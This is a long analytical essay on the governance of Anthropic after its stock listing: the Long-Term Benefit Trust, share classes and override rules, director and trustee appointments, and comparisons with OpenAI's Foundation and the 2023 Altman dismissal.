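Founder LLC's voting percentage is fixed, so the company can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing it. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder still with the company has one vote inside Founder LLC, and the majority decides how to cast the Class F vote. Four of the seven founders can therefore outvote every public investor. By Financial Express' figures, the founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, some in the form of options. These shares amount to roughly an eighth of the company and would bring the founders' combined vote on general matters to around 56%.

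The founders still can't remove the Trust or change its powers through the charter as long as the directors elected by the Trust oppose the change. Under Delaware's ordinary rules, the directors must propose a charter change before stockholders vote on it, and the Trust elects four of the seven directors (one of those seats has a special rule of its own). Delaware law also gives a class of stock a separate vote on any charter change that would harm its own rights. The trustees can't change the founders' powers either, because Founder LLC would vote against it.

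The Trust Agreement may provide a way around this stalemate. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which suggests that the override survived the listing in some form. He also explains that employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity. If those shares help to decide an override, the employees who have pledged the most stock will have the most say. That should reassure anyone who feared that profit-seeking investors would abolish the Trust. But these employees work for the founders, and many will trust the founders more than they trust five part-time trustees.

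An outsider needs the Trust Agreement itself to determine how strong the override is, because a summary in a prospectus can leave out the conditions that matter most. They can look for it among the 33 exhibits that Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, says accompanied the registration statement. The agreement should show how large a majority stockholders need, whether the Class F vote counts towards it, and whether an override could also reverse a decision that the trustees or their directors have already made.

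Whether Class F shares count in an override vote could matter more than the percentage required. Suppose an override requires 75% of the votes. If Class F shares count, the founders start with 50.1% and need half of the remaining votes, while outside investors can never succeed without them. If only Class A shares count, the founders have perhaps an eighth of the votes or a little more, so investors could reach 75% over their objections.

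Investors can also exert pressure without voting. Rijo reports that one agreement lets Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If the trustees' directors delayed an important release and the company missed a target, Google might be able to withhold money. Another agreement caps Amazon's stake at 12%, which limits its influence if its shares ever gain votes. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unconnected buyer, so the group of voting shareholders will change as Google and Amazon sell.

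The arrangement will also change when the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone, and the employees' Class E shares expire together with the founders' Class F share. The Trust may therefore become harder to overrule over time, which counts in the structure's favour if we test it by imagining that the founders have left. But Mowshowitz thinks the Class F share will probably last until long after Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. In that case, the Trust would reach its full strength only after the decisions the company created it for.

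### What is left if the Trust goes

Anthropic has planned for the loss of both special shares. Reuters, citing the filing, reported in an article carried by The Standard of Hong Kong that once the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. Since only about a third of the seats will then come up for election each year, a hostile buyer would usually need two annual elections to win a majority. Many American companies once used this arrangement to slow takeovers, but most large ones have abandoned it.

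The plan for the Class T share is weaker. If the share passed to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic wrote that such arrangements should "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Outsiders would then have to rely on the duty of every public benefit corporation to balance profit against other interests, and on whoever could sue its directors.

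In Delaware, only stockholders can sue to enforce that duty. Someone harmed by an AI system might sue over the harm, but could not sue the directors for giving safety too little weight.

Stockholders who sue must also together hold a minimum amount of stock. In a private company, the minimum is 2% of the outstanding shares. In a listed company, it is either 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore lowered the minimum from 2% of the company, worth about $22 billion at the listing price, to $2 million, or around 24,100 shares. A university endowment or a charity that cares about AI safety can now afford enough shares to sue, which was close to impossible when the company was private.

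The Trust itself does not seem to meet this requirement, because its single Class T share is a tiny fraction of the outstanding stock and has no economic rights or market price. If the trustees thought the directors were neglecting the mission, they would have to replace directors or find a stockholder willing to sue.

Even a plaintiff with enough shares would probably lose. A court must accept the directors' balancing if they informed themselves, had no personal interest in the decision, and reached a result that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Directors who read the safety tests, discussed the risks for an afternoon and then approved a profitable release would usually meet that standard. A suit might still succeed against directors who never considered safety, and it might force the company to hand over documents. Delaware's courts have rarely applied these rules, so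 it is unclear how they would treat a case in which the harm was catastrophic but uncertain.

### Why a prospectus binds more than a blog post

The listing also increased the legal risk to Anthropic if some of its statements about the Trust are wrong. The Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration statement, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The directors, the officers who signed the document and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable unless they show that they investigated properly. They therefore have a reason to check that the Trust has the powers Anthropic describes.

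A blog post gets much less of this checking. Investors can sue over a false post if it affects their decision to trade, but they generally have to prove that the company knew the post was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Before the listing, a vague description of the Trust on Anthropic's website carried little legal risk. If the prospectus had omitted an important power to abolish the Trust, the company might have faced claims from the buyers of $81.3 billion in shares.

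This protection covers only what was true when the registration statement took effect. Anthropic could describe the Trust accurately and change it the following year. As a listed company, it must normally report a change to its charter or bylaws within four business days. But outsiders may not learn of an amendment to the Trust Agreement unless it is important enough to investors for another disclosure rule to cover it.

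Securities law also protects investors from losing money, so it is poorly suited to enforcing a promise to the public. Suppose Anthropic had overstated the trustees' power and the truth came out. The share price might well rise, because investors would learn that nobody could stop a profitable release. Buyers would then have no loss to recover, and the people who had relied on the Trust for protection would have no claim.

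Anthropic's warnings to investors about the Trust's power are weak evidence that the power is real. The Straits Times quotes Anthropic as telling investors that its governance could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". NDTV Profit reports a similar warning that the company might delay or abandon opportunities. A careful lawyer would include such warnings whether or not the trustees could stop anything, because no investor will sue over a risk that never materialises. Outsiders can learn more from the exact voting rules, since a mistake in those would be easy to prove.

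### OpenAI's conditions from two states

OpenAI's investors cannot dismiss the OpenAI Foundation, even by a supermajority, because the company began as a charity. American charities hold their assets for a public purpose, and state attorneys general can sue to enforce that purpose. OpenAI therefore needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters, to let its restructuring go ahead. In October 2025, California's attorney general signed a memorandum of understanding with the company, and Delaware's stated that she had no objection, subject to certain conditions.

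These conditions on OpenAI go further than anything Anthropic has granted its Trust. They preserve the Foundation's power over appointments and its committee's veto on safety, and they require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests, on safety and security issues. According to a summary by Fried and Reiter, the Foundation can also veto major transactions. OpenAI must give the authorities advance notice of significant governance changes.

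OpenAI accepted these terms because it needed permission, so they are weak evidence of what its managers wanted. Fried and Reiter believe that OpenAI tried to curb the Foundation's power in 2025 and found this difficult because of its history as a regulated nonprofit. The terms are better evidence of the Foundation's power because they survived that attempt.

Only the attorneys general can enforce the conditions. An employee who learned that management had ignored the committee could report it to them but could not normally sue in their place. Both officials are elected and have many other duties, and their successors may care less about AI. The attorneys general also depend heavily on what OpenAI tells them. The committee could plausibly stop raising objections, since the Foundation and the company share so many directors. That would not break any condition, so the attorneys general would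 have nothing to enforce.

OpenAI would have to persuade the officials to loosen the conditions. Fried expects that the company may try if the terms get in the way of a stock market listing, and told Fortune (2026) that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". But the officials would gain no money by agreeing, whereas the people who can approve an override at Anthropic own stock, work for the company or founded it.

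### Does the override silence trustees or discipline them?

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, prefer Anthropic's arrangement because of the override, which they call a "kill switch", even though the difference just described would seem to favour OpenAI's. They start from the problem of giving trustees a reason to do their job well. A company can tie a manager's pay to profit, but benefit to humanity is too open-ended to base a bonus on. Trustees who choose their own successors also answer to nobody, which makes them "agents without principals".

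Critics usually fear that guardians will do too little, because investors, founders and employees with shares will press them to give way. Fried and Reiter share this fear but add that guardians may also do too much. They point to OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023 and to an earlier dispute at Ben & Jerry's. In both cases, they argue, guardians whom investors could not remove harmed the investors and brought about the opposite of what the guardians themselves wanted. At OpenAI, the researchers who cared most about safety later left to start competing companies. Trustees who know that a supermajority can remove them should be more careful, and investors can remove them if they are not.

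Fried and Reiter concede that the override also makes trustees more likely to do too little. They do not claim to know whether society is better off with guardians whom investors can't remove. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.

The evidence is thin, because it comes from two companies, and it is probably one-sided. Trustees who intervene too much cause lawsuits and headlines, but when trustees approve a release they should have stopped, nobody hears about it unless something goes badly wrong. Counting public failures therefore makes excessive intervention look like the bigger problem. The lack of public conflict at Anthropic since 2023 doesn't show that the override works, because the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted about two decades before it broke down in public.

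Stein-Perlman worries that the mere threat of an override can silence trustees, but the OpenAI case suggests that abolishing Anthropic's override would free its trustees less than he might hope. OpenAI's investors had no override in 2023, yet the board reversed its decision after about 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Similar pressure from staff and business partners could silence Anthropic's trustees even if no investor could legally remove them.

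A simple calculation helps to show when a threat of override would silence trustees. Suppose they believe that blocking a release would do an amount of good v, provided the block stands. Let L be the value they place on keeping their powers for later occasions, and p the chance that stockholders respond by reversing the block and abolishing the Trust. The trustees then expect to gain (1 − p)v and to lose pL, so they will act only if

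v > L × p / (1 − p)

If p is 10%, trustees will act whenever the good they expect is more than about a ninth of L. The threshold rises to L if p is 50%, and to nine times L if p is 90%. As Fried and Reiter would hope, the threat of dismissal stops trustees from fighting over small matters long before it stops them from fighting over large ones. A trustee who expects a catastrophe should act even if dismissal is likely.

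However, p will vary from case to case. Stockholders have little reason to organise an override over a delay that costs the company $100 million, but a strong reason if it costs $50 billion. If the model turns out to be dangerous, most of the harm will fall on the public rather than on them. The risk of an override is therefore highest when a release is very profitable for stockholders and dangerous mainly for others. Anthropic created the Trust for such cases, so Stein-Perlman's argument is stronger here.

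Both arguments also depend on who can use the override. Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026, months before Anthropic filed its prospectus, and they defend the override as a way to keep trustees accountable to investors. If the founders and employees now control it, that defence mostly fails, because investors could not remove extreme trustees without the founders' help. The founders could also threaten trustees whose job includes checking them. Stein-Perlman's objection would still apply in a different form, with trustees keeping quiet for fear of management.

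Fried and Reiter also argue that, whoever holds the override, a single company with strong trustees may do little for the public if its rivals have none, because the rivals will rush to take the profitable opportunities it gives up. They conclude that regulators should not count on companies to install such trustees voluntarily, at least not without an override that would weaken the trustees. This gives reason to doubt how much any one oversight body can achieve, but it doesn't help an outsider decide whether a particular one is real.

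### Stronger terms

Anthropic could keep an override and still make it harder to use against an inconvenient decision. Each of the terms below would give outsiders better evidence than they have had so far, though their drawbacks differ greatly.

| Term | What it would prevent | What an honest company gives up | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the full agreement | Hidden thresholds and exceptions | Some privacy, and perhaps lawsuits over the wording | Weak terms remain weak |
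| Public notice of every change | Quiet amendments | Very little | Stockholders can make the change openly |
| A waiting period before an override takes effect | Overruling the trustees to rescue one release | Bad trustees stay for some months longer | Stockholders can start the process early, as a threat |
| A trustee veto over amendments | Any change to the trustees' powers without their consent | The ability to repair a bad design | Trustees may consent under pressure |
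| Enforcement by an outside party | The company and its stockholders both ignoring the agreement | Control over when it goes to court | The outside party may do nothing |

Meta provides a precedent for the two terms that are easiest to adopt. It set up a trust to fund and protect its Oversight Board, which rules on disputes about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The board published amendments to the trust agreement with the full amended text (Oversight Board, 2023) and later released the December 2025 version (Oversight Board, 2026). Anyone can see which clauses Meta deleted and what replaced them. In one amended passage, Meta and any other company that funds the trust commit that they "intend to follow" the board's individual content decisions. This is weaker than a promise to follow them, and outsiders can notice the difference because they have the text.

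The precedent also makes secrecy harder to excuse. Meta, a large listed company with as many lawyers and business secrets as Anthropic, published its agreement without obvious damage. That strengthens Stein-Perlman's inference from Anthropic's failure to publish. But agreeing to publish would prove only that the company is willing to let readers know the terms. Readers would still need to examine the terms for evidence of who holds power.

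A waiting period offers the most benefit relative to its drawbacks, but it has to be drafted carefully. Suppose the trustees' directors have delayed a release, and stockholders then vote to abolish the Trust. If the vote takes effect after six months and the delay stands until then, the trustees have six months to publish their reasons, and regulators have time to investigate them. Investors can still remove trustees who persist in a foolish policy, which preserves the accountability that Fried and Reiter want. But if the vote suspends the trustees' powers at once and only the paperwork takes six months, the waiting period protects nobody. Stockholders could also evade the waiting period by voting for an override in advance and holding it until needed, unless the agreement required a fresh vote for each dispute.

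A trustee veto would almost completely remove Stein-Perlman's worry about overrides, but it would carry the risk that Fried and Reiter describe. A company could limit that risk by letting a court remove trustees for serious misconduct, or by letting the veto lapse after a number of years unless the stockholders renew it. Founders who accepted even a temporary veto would give up the power to overrule the trustees during the years they expect to matter most. Founders who secretly meant to keep control would lose much more by this than founders who did not.

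An agreement that only the company and its stockholders can enforce is of little use when both want to break it. The other terms share this weakness, and giving an outside party the power to enforce them addresses it. State attorneys general already do this for charities, and a company could organise its trust as a charitable one to bring it under their supervision. The company could also name a university or a public-interest group in the agreement, give it the right to sue, and set aside money for its legal costs that management cannot touch. The organisation would need to be one that does not depend on the company for donations or research grants, since a dependent one would have reason not to sue.

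## Choosing and removing directors and trustees

If the trustees and the directors they elect always sided with management, even the strongest agreement would not restrain anyone. The Trust acts mainly by choosing people, so most of its public record consists of appointments. Outsiders can easily misread those appointments because a company rarely reveals whom it would have chosen without the Trust.

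### Why a welcome appointment proves little

Suppose trustees have to fill a board seat from ten qualified candidates, eight of whom management would be happy with. Trustees who ignore management's wishes will still pick one of those eight about 80% of the time. Trustees who merely approve management's choice will do so almost every time, say 99%. If the new director is one of the eight, the likelihood ratio for real oversight is therefore about 0.8, and an outsider who thought there was a 30% chance of real oversight should lower that to about 26%. If the new director is one of the other two, the ratio is 20 and the estimate rises to about 90%.

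In this example, an appointment that management welcomes is weak evidence that the trustees lack power. It is even weaker if trustees and management value the same qualities, because even powerful trustees would then seldom choose anyone management disliked.

Outsiders rarely learn which candidates management opposed, so it would help to know who first proposed each candidate. An appointment is also stronger evidence of real governance if the trustees make it by a deadline fixed in advance, because without a deadline, a company that prefers its current board can keep postponing the change. The appointee should have no financial stake in the decisions they will make and know enough to challenge the company's staff.

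Removing a director would be stronger evidence of real oversight than appointing one, because management can often accept one more director but will resist losing an ally. There is no public record of the Trust removing anyone from Anthropic's board.

### A majority that came late

TIME reported in May 2024 that the Trust could elect one of the five directors, and that this would rise to two in July and three in November. The Trust appointed its first director that month, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, left the board at the same time. The board stayed at four people, with a technology executive in place of a specialist in the risks of AI.

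The trustees announced their next choice in May 2025, six months after they should have gained the right to fill three seats. They appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, who had served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. In Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, cites Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and interest in AI's effects on society. Hastings had recently given Bowdoin College $50 million for research on AI and humanity. Management could easily have chosen him too, since a growing company can clearly use such an experienced director.

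In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Chris Liddell had joined the board. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. In April the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board.

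That was 17 months after the date TIME had given for the Trust's third seat, though well within the four-year limit Anthropic had set in 2023. The delay doesn't prove that management held seats back, because TIME's dates were for when the trustees would gain the right to elect directors, and the trustees may have been slow to find people they wanted. But a right left unused for a year gives outsiders little evidence that the trustees have power, and the existing directors kept their influence in the meantime.

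Kreps stepped down on 22 May 2026, 38 days after Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust were a majority of the board. That left six directors, at most three of them appointed by the Trust. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic writes that the Trust's directors will be a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. Authorized seats include empty ones, so the Trust can have the right to appoint a majority of the board without its appointees holding a majority of the votes.

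His resignation is hard to interpret, because directors leave for many reasons and a private company does not have to give any. Now that Anthropic is listed, it must report within four business days if a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations or policies. Future board departures should therefore be more informative, although the rule does not cover trustees.

### Which four directors counted

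The seven directors in April 2026 were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. Anthropic had publicly credited the Trust with appointing only three of them, Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, which is one short of a majority.

The fourth was probably Liddell. If the Trust chose him, stockholders had elected the two Amodeis and Razavi, which fits the division of seats that Anthropic later adopted for its listing. However, Anthropic did not say that the Trust had appointed him. It published comments only from Liddell and Daniela Amodei, whereas Shah had explained the choice of Hastings and later did the same for Narasimhan.

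Some people who follow Anthropic's governance closely think the fourth was Daniela Amodei. They believe ordinary stockholders filled her seat until November 2024, when that right passed to the Trust, and that the trustees then left her in place. The date matches TIME's schedule, and the theory would explain why Anthropic didn't credit the Trust with appointing Liddell. But none of Anthropic's announcements of new directors confirms it, and "Trust-appointed" would be an odd description of a co-founder who was on the board before the Trust elected anyone.

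Whether the fourth director was Liddell or Daniela Amodei affects how well the majority could check management. If it was Liddell, the trustees had picked four of the seven people who would vote in a dispute with management. If it was Amodei, they had picked three, and the majority depended on the vote of the company's president, who is also the chief executive's sister. The trustees could have replaced her, so keeping her would have been their decision, but it is also the decision management would have wanted.

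Anthropic could clear this up in one sentence. Six months after the April statement, Kahn (2026) still wrote in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the Trust would "eventually" have the majority.

### The seventh director

Anthropic's listing introduced a special rule for the board seat that gives the Trust its majority. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three directors directly and other stockholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but it cannot seat or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Head Topics expects the founders to control.

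Head Topics's account needs checking because the outlet used AI to help rewrite an Associated Press story and gives the founders' share of the vote as 51%, while the filing gives 50.1%. The filing's cover is consistent with such a rule, since Anthropic says there only that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove its directors. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, also calls one of the Trust's seats "trickier" than the others. Neither remark establishes the exact terms, such as whether the committee may reject one nominee after another. Readers can look for those terms in the charter, the bylaws and the trust and founder agreements, which Rijo lists among the exhibits.

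If Head Topics describes the rule correctly, the committee's membership matters a great deal. Daniela Amodei can sit on it only because the Trust's right to elect a majority of the board exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's usual rule on independence. That right would therefore have helped the founders gain a veto over the director whose seat gives the Trust an actual majority.

Suppose management and the three directors elected by stockholders want to release a model, but the Trust's three directors want to delay it. A board normally acts by majority vote, so a tied motion fails unless the bylaws give someone a casting vote. Without one, the tie would defeat a motion to approve the release, but it would also defeat a motion to delay it.

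| Seventh seat | Management may release unless the board votes to stop it | Management needs the board's approval to release |
|---|---|---|
| Filled by someone who sides with the Trust's three | Delayed, 4–3 | Delayed, 4–3 |
| Filled by someone who sides with the other three | Released, 4–3 | Released, 4–3 |
| Empty | Released, because the motion to stop it ties | Delayed, because the motion to approve it ties |

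If the board has to vote to stop a release, an empty seat helps management. The founders could then reject the trustees' nominees without losing anything, and the trustees would have to offer someone more agreeable or go without a fourth director. If management needs the board's approval to release, an empty seat helps the trustees, and the founders have reason to accept a nominee quickly. Since executives normally run the business day to day, management will have the advantage unless the board has reserved release decisions for itself, so reserving them could matter as much as the seventh seat.

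A seventh director who takes office may be fairly independent. The trustees could not remove this director for voting with management unless the founders' committee agreed. The founders presumably couldn't remove the director for voting with the trustees, since the seat belongs to the Trust.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Trust and Founder LLC can together elect every director, and that Founder LLC normally decides who gets the stockholders' seats. The founders and the trustees can therefore each count on three directors at most, so neither group can assemble four votes alone.

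After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, a company might reasonably want a rule that prevents four people chosen by the same small group from dismissing its own. Under this rule, the Trust's three directors could dismiss Anthropic's chief executive only with the support of someone the founders' committee had accepted, or of a director elected by stockholders. But the rule would protect him equally if the trustees had good reason to want him dismissed. A company with nominal oversight would insist on a rule like this, and one with real oversight might also want it, so the rule is mild evidence against the Trust's power. It is more accurate to say that the trustees can choose three directors freely and have a share in choosing a fourth than to say that they control the board.

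### Nine trustees in three years

The trustees have changed even more often than the directors they elect.

| Trustee | Background | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of RAND, a policy research organisation | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | 2023 to April 2024 |
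| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zachary Robinson | Chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of California's Supreme Court | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
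| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard | Since October 2026 |

The Trust is meant to have five trustees, according to Financial Express, but Kahn names only four who were serving on 21 October 2026 and reports one vacancy. Some accounts of the listing, including Head Topics', refer to five trustees, which is the number of seats. Going by the announced changes, the Trust has not had all five members since Matheny left in December 2023, and at times it has had only three. If three trustees decide by majority, two people could choose the directors who are supposed to keep a trillion-dollar company to its mission. The trustees fill vacancies themselves, so the gaps may only mean that they are selective. But nobody seems to have treated filling the vacancies as urgent, even in the months before the listing.

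The trustees have to consult the company before they choose a new member, which in practice can mean anything from a courtesy call to a veto. In a statement Anthropic published when Fontaine joined, he mentioned conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and with the Trust's team. Dario Amodei welcomed him and cited his own long-held belief that democracies should lead in developing AI responsibly. Fontaine may be an excellent trustee, but management would probably have been glad to choose him itself.

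Cuéllar's departure raises more doubt about the trustees' independence than anything else in the record. He left after about seven months as a trustee to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees can't hold a financial stake in the company, but they can evidently leave to work for it. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. Still, a trustee who might want such a job later has a reason to stay on good terms with management, and outsiders can't tell which trustees might want one.

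The other departures are less informative. Matheny left to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano took a job at the American government's AI Safety Institute. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms and praised Anthropic's leadership when they left. Nobody has publicly left in protest, but that is weak evidence either way, as is a record without vetoes.

### Should trustees be experts in AI safety?

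Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise in 2023, and the prospectus does the same. Christiano had spent years on technical AI safety research, and Matheny had worked on catastrophic risks from technology. The Trust has not replaced either of them with someone of a similar background. None of the four trustees serving in October 2026 had made a career of AI safety, which helps explain why Mowshowitz sees the Trust as a body for general good governance.

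There is a good case for other kinds of expertise, because trustees choose directors and give advice rather than test models. When Cuéllar joined, Shah argued in a statement published by Anthropic (2026) that AI was becoming a factor in competition between states and that the Trust needed people who understood it. Fontaine had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, and would know how governments might use or seize a powerful model. Bernanke led a central bank, an institution that has to make decisions powerful people dislike. Stubbs helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government on defence. He should be able to follow a technical argument about safety tests even if he has never designed one.

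People from other fields may also take the gravest risks seriously. Bernanke recommended a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. A trustee persuaded by such arguments may be harder to reassure than a specialist who has grown used to them.

However, the directors seem to have the same gap. The Standard names Narasimhan and Liddell as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan's experience is highly relevant, because he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in an industry where a regulator can refuse a product after the company has spent a fortune on it. But drug companies have established ways of testing whether a medicine is safe, whereas researchers still disagree about how to test whether an AI model would deceive its makers. If neither the trustees nor the directors can judge such a test, they will depend on management's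 staff to warn them. Their own advisers, or a single specialist on each body, could fill part of the gap.

### The same people on both of OpenAI's boards

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint directors without the consent of a founders' committee, but nearly all of the Foundation's own directors sit on the board they are supposed to check. By contrast, none of the four trustees Kahn names sits on Anthropic's board.

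Suppose seven people serve on both of OpenAI's boards and an eighth serves only on the Foundation's. The company's board approves a risky release by five votes to two. If the Foundation reviews the decision, the same five people are a majority of its eight directors, and the objectors have at most three votes. The Foundation can overrule the company only if at least one of the five changes their mind. To replace a majority of the company's directors, the Foundation's directors would have to vote some of their own members off the company's board.

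In October 2025 Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chaired the Safety and Security Committee, was the exception to the overlap. He sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's, whose meetings he could attend as an observer. The separation between the two boards therefore depended on him alone, as the only person who could judge a release without having helped to approve the business plan behind it.

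One advantage of the overlap is that directors who serve on both boards know what the company is planning, whereas Anthropic's trustees have to ask, and the company can withhold some answers. The attorneys general also require the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety questions, so in principle the same person should reach the same conclusion on either board. But people are reluctant to reverse a decision they have just made, and a director who has spent months raising money for a product will find it hard to ignore the money when judging its safety.

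Gioino reports that Altman himself selected the current board. If so, the overlap is more worrying, because Altman's decisions are the ones that most need checking and he chose the people who check them.

### Making appointments better evidence

The easiest improvement would be to publish a table showing who elected each director and when. American rules already require a listed company to describe any arrangement under which someone became a director, so Anthropic should have to be clearer about this than it was with Liddell. Publishing the table would prove little by itself, because a company with nominal oversight could do the same, but outsiders need it to know which appointments to examine.

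Selection criteria are more useful if the trustees publish them before they start looking for candidates. Shah gave reasons for choosing Hastings after the choice was made, and anyone can write reasons to fit a person they have already picked. If the Trust announced that its next member must have a record of research in AI safety, outsiders could check whether it followed that rule. The trustees could also report each year, without naming rejected candidates, how many candidates management had proposed and how often the trustees had chosen someone over management's objections.

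OpenAI could require that most of the Foundation's directors not sit on the company's board. The new directors would need time to learn the business, and managers who are willing to obey the Foundation would lose some convenience, but managers who rely on friendly directors to approve everything would lose much more. Adopting the requirement would therefore be good evidence that the managers are willing to obey the Foundation, provided they did not also choose the new directors.

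Longer fixed terms would protect trustees who make themselves unpopular. With one-year terms, a difficult trustee's term can run out within months, and nobody has to justify a removal. Governors of the Federal Reserve have terms of up to 14 years, partly to shield them from political pressure. A single term of five or six years might suit the Trust better than either, with a court able to remove a trustee for serious misconduct. The drawback is that mediocre trustees would also stay. The Trust should combine longer terms with a ban on trustees working for Anthropic for about two years after they leave. The ban would deal with the problem that Cuéllar's move exposed.

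Appointing a known critic would give outsiders better evidence than any of these rules, because management is most likely to oppose such a candidate. Management would be much less comfortable with a critic who has called for Anthropic to delay a profitable model than with one who wants it to give more to charity. A single critic among five trustees could request documents, question the directors and resign in public, even if the company accepted them for show and the other trustees outvoted them every time. Critics can also have poor judgement, so the trustees would need to look for more than hostility. The Trust had an empty seat in October 2026 and could give it to such a person without changing its legal documents.

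## Using a power against management's wishes

A critic among the trustees helps the public only if their objections can change what the company does. The best evidence of this is a decision that management opposed but could not undo.

Management's allies must also have had time to fight back. If they reverse the decision, outsiders learn that the oversight body's members were willing to act, which members of a body that exists only for show seldom are. Outsiders also learn that someone else could overrule the members. It then matters who did this and how, because they could probably do it again.

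### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could choose their own successors and had about as much formal power as an oversight body can have. OpenAI had advised investors in writing to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

The board had six members. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI, while Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley did not. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and they made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit company, had a few minutes' notice.

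Fried and Reiter reconstruct the resistance from press reports. Microsoft publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI, while Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors privately pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company collapse. One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. On 19 November, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that it stood by its decision. Microsoft then said that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.

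The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, who publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. On 22 November, the board agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive. Every remaining director except D'Angelo was to leave, two new directors joined him, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman returned to the board in March 2024.

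The directors gave way because they would have had almost nothing to govern if the staff had left, although no court had overturned the dismissal and no investor had voted against it. A better-prepared board might have won with the same legal rights. The directors gave their largest partner almost no warning and their staff hardly any explanation, and they went through two interim chief executives in three days.

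It is also unclear how far the dispute was about safety. According to Fried and Reiter, safety concerns apparently played at least some part. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode, and the company published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from worries about product safety. OpenAI did not publish the full review, so outsiders have only the winning side's summary.

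In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that much of the material came from Murati. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. Gioino reports that former directors testified that Altman had misled them. The jury ruled against Musk in May 2026, but his case concerned promises made when OpenAI was founded, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right.

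If this testimony is accurate, the board had trouble using its power long before November 2023. Directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them may not know that there is anything to stop. According to one press account cited by Fried and Reiter, the board learned of ChatGPT's release only after it had happened. The testimony also shows that the directors could count on little support, since the two executives who had supplied the case against Altman both signed the letter demanding his return.

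### Power that no charter mentions

OpenAI's governing documents gave neither its employees nor Microsoft a vote on who should be chief executive. Together they could still decide the matter, because Microsoft offered the employees jobs and had the computers, the money and the rights to use much of OpenAI's technology. Without that offer, 700 people would have had to look for jobs separately, and many would have stayed. Microsoft needed the employees too, since its new research team would have had hardly anyone in it if they hadn't been willing to join.

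The employees probably had mixed motives. Many admired Altman, and many also hoped to sell shares in a planned deal, led by Thrive, that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The crisis put that deal at risk. Someone with doubts about Altman might also have signed after seeing that most colleagues had, since there was little point in staying if the others left.

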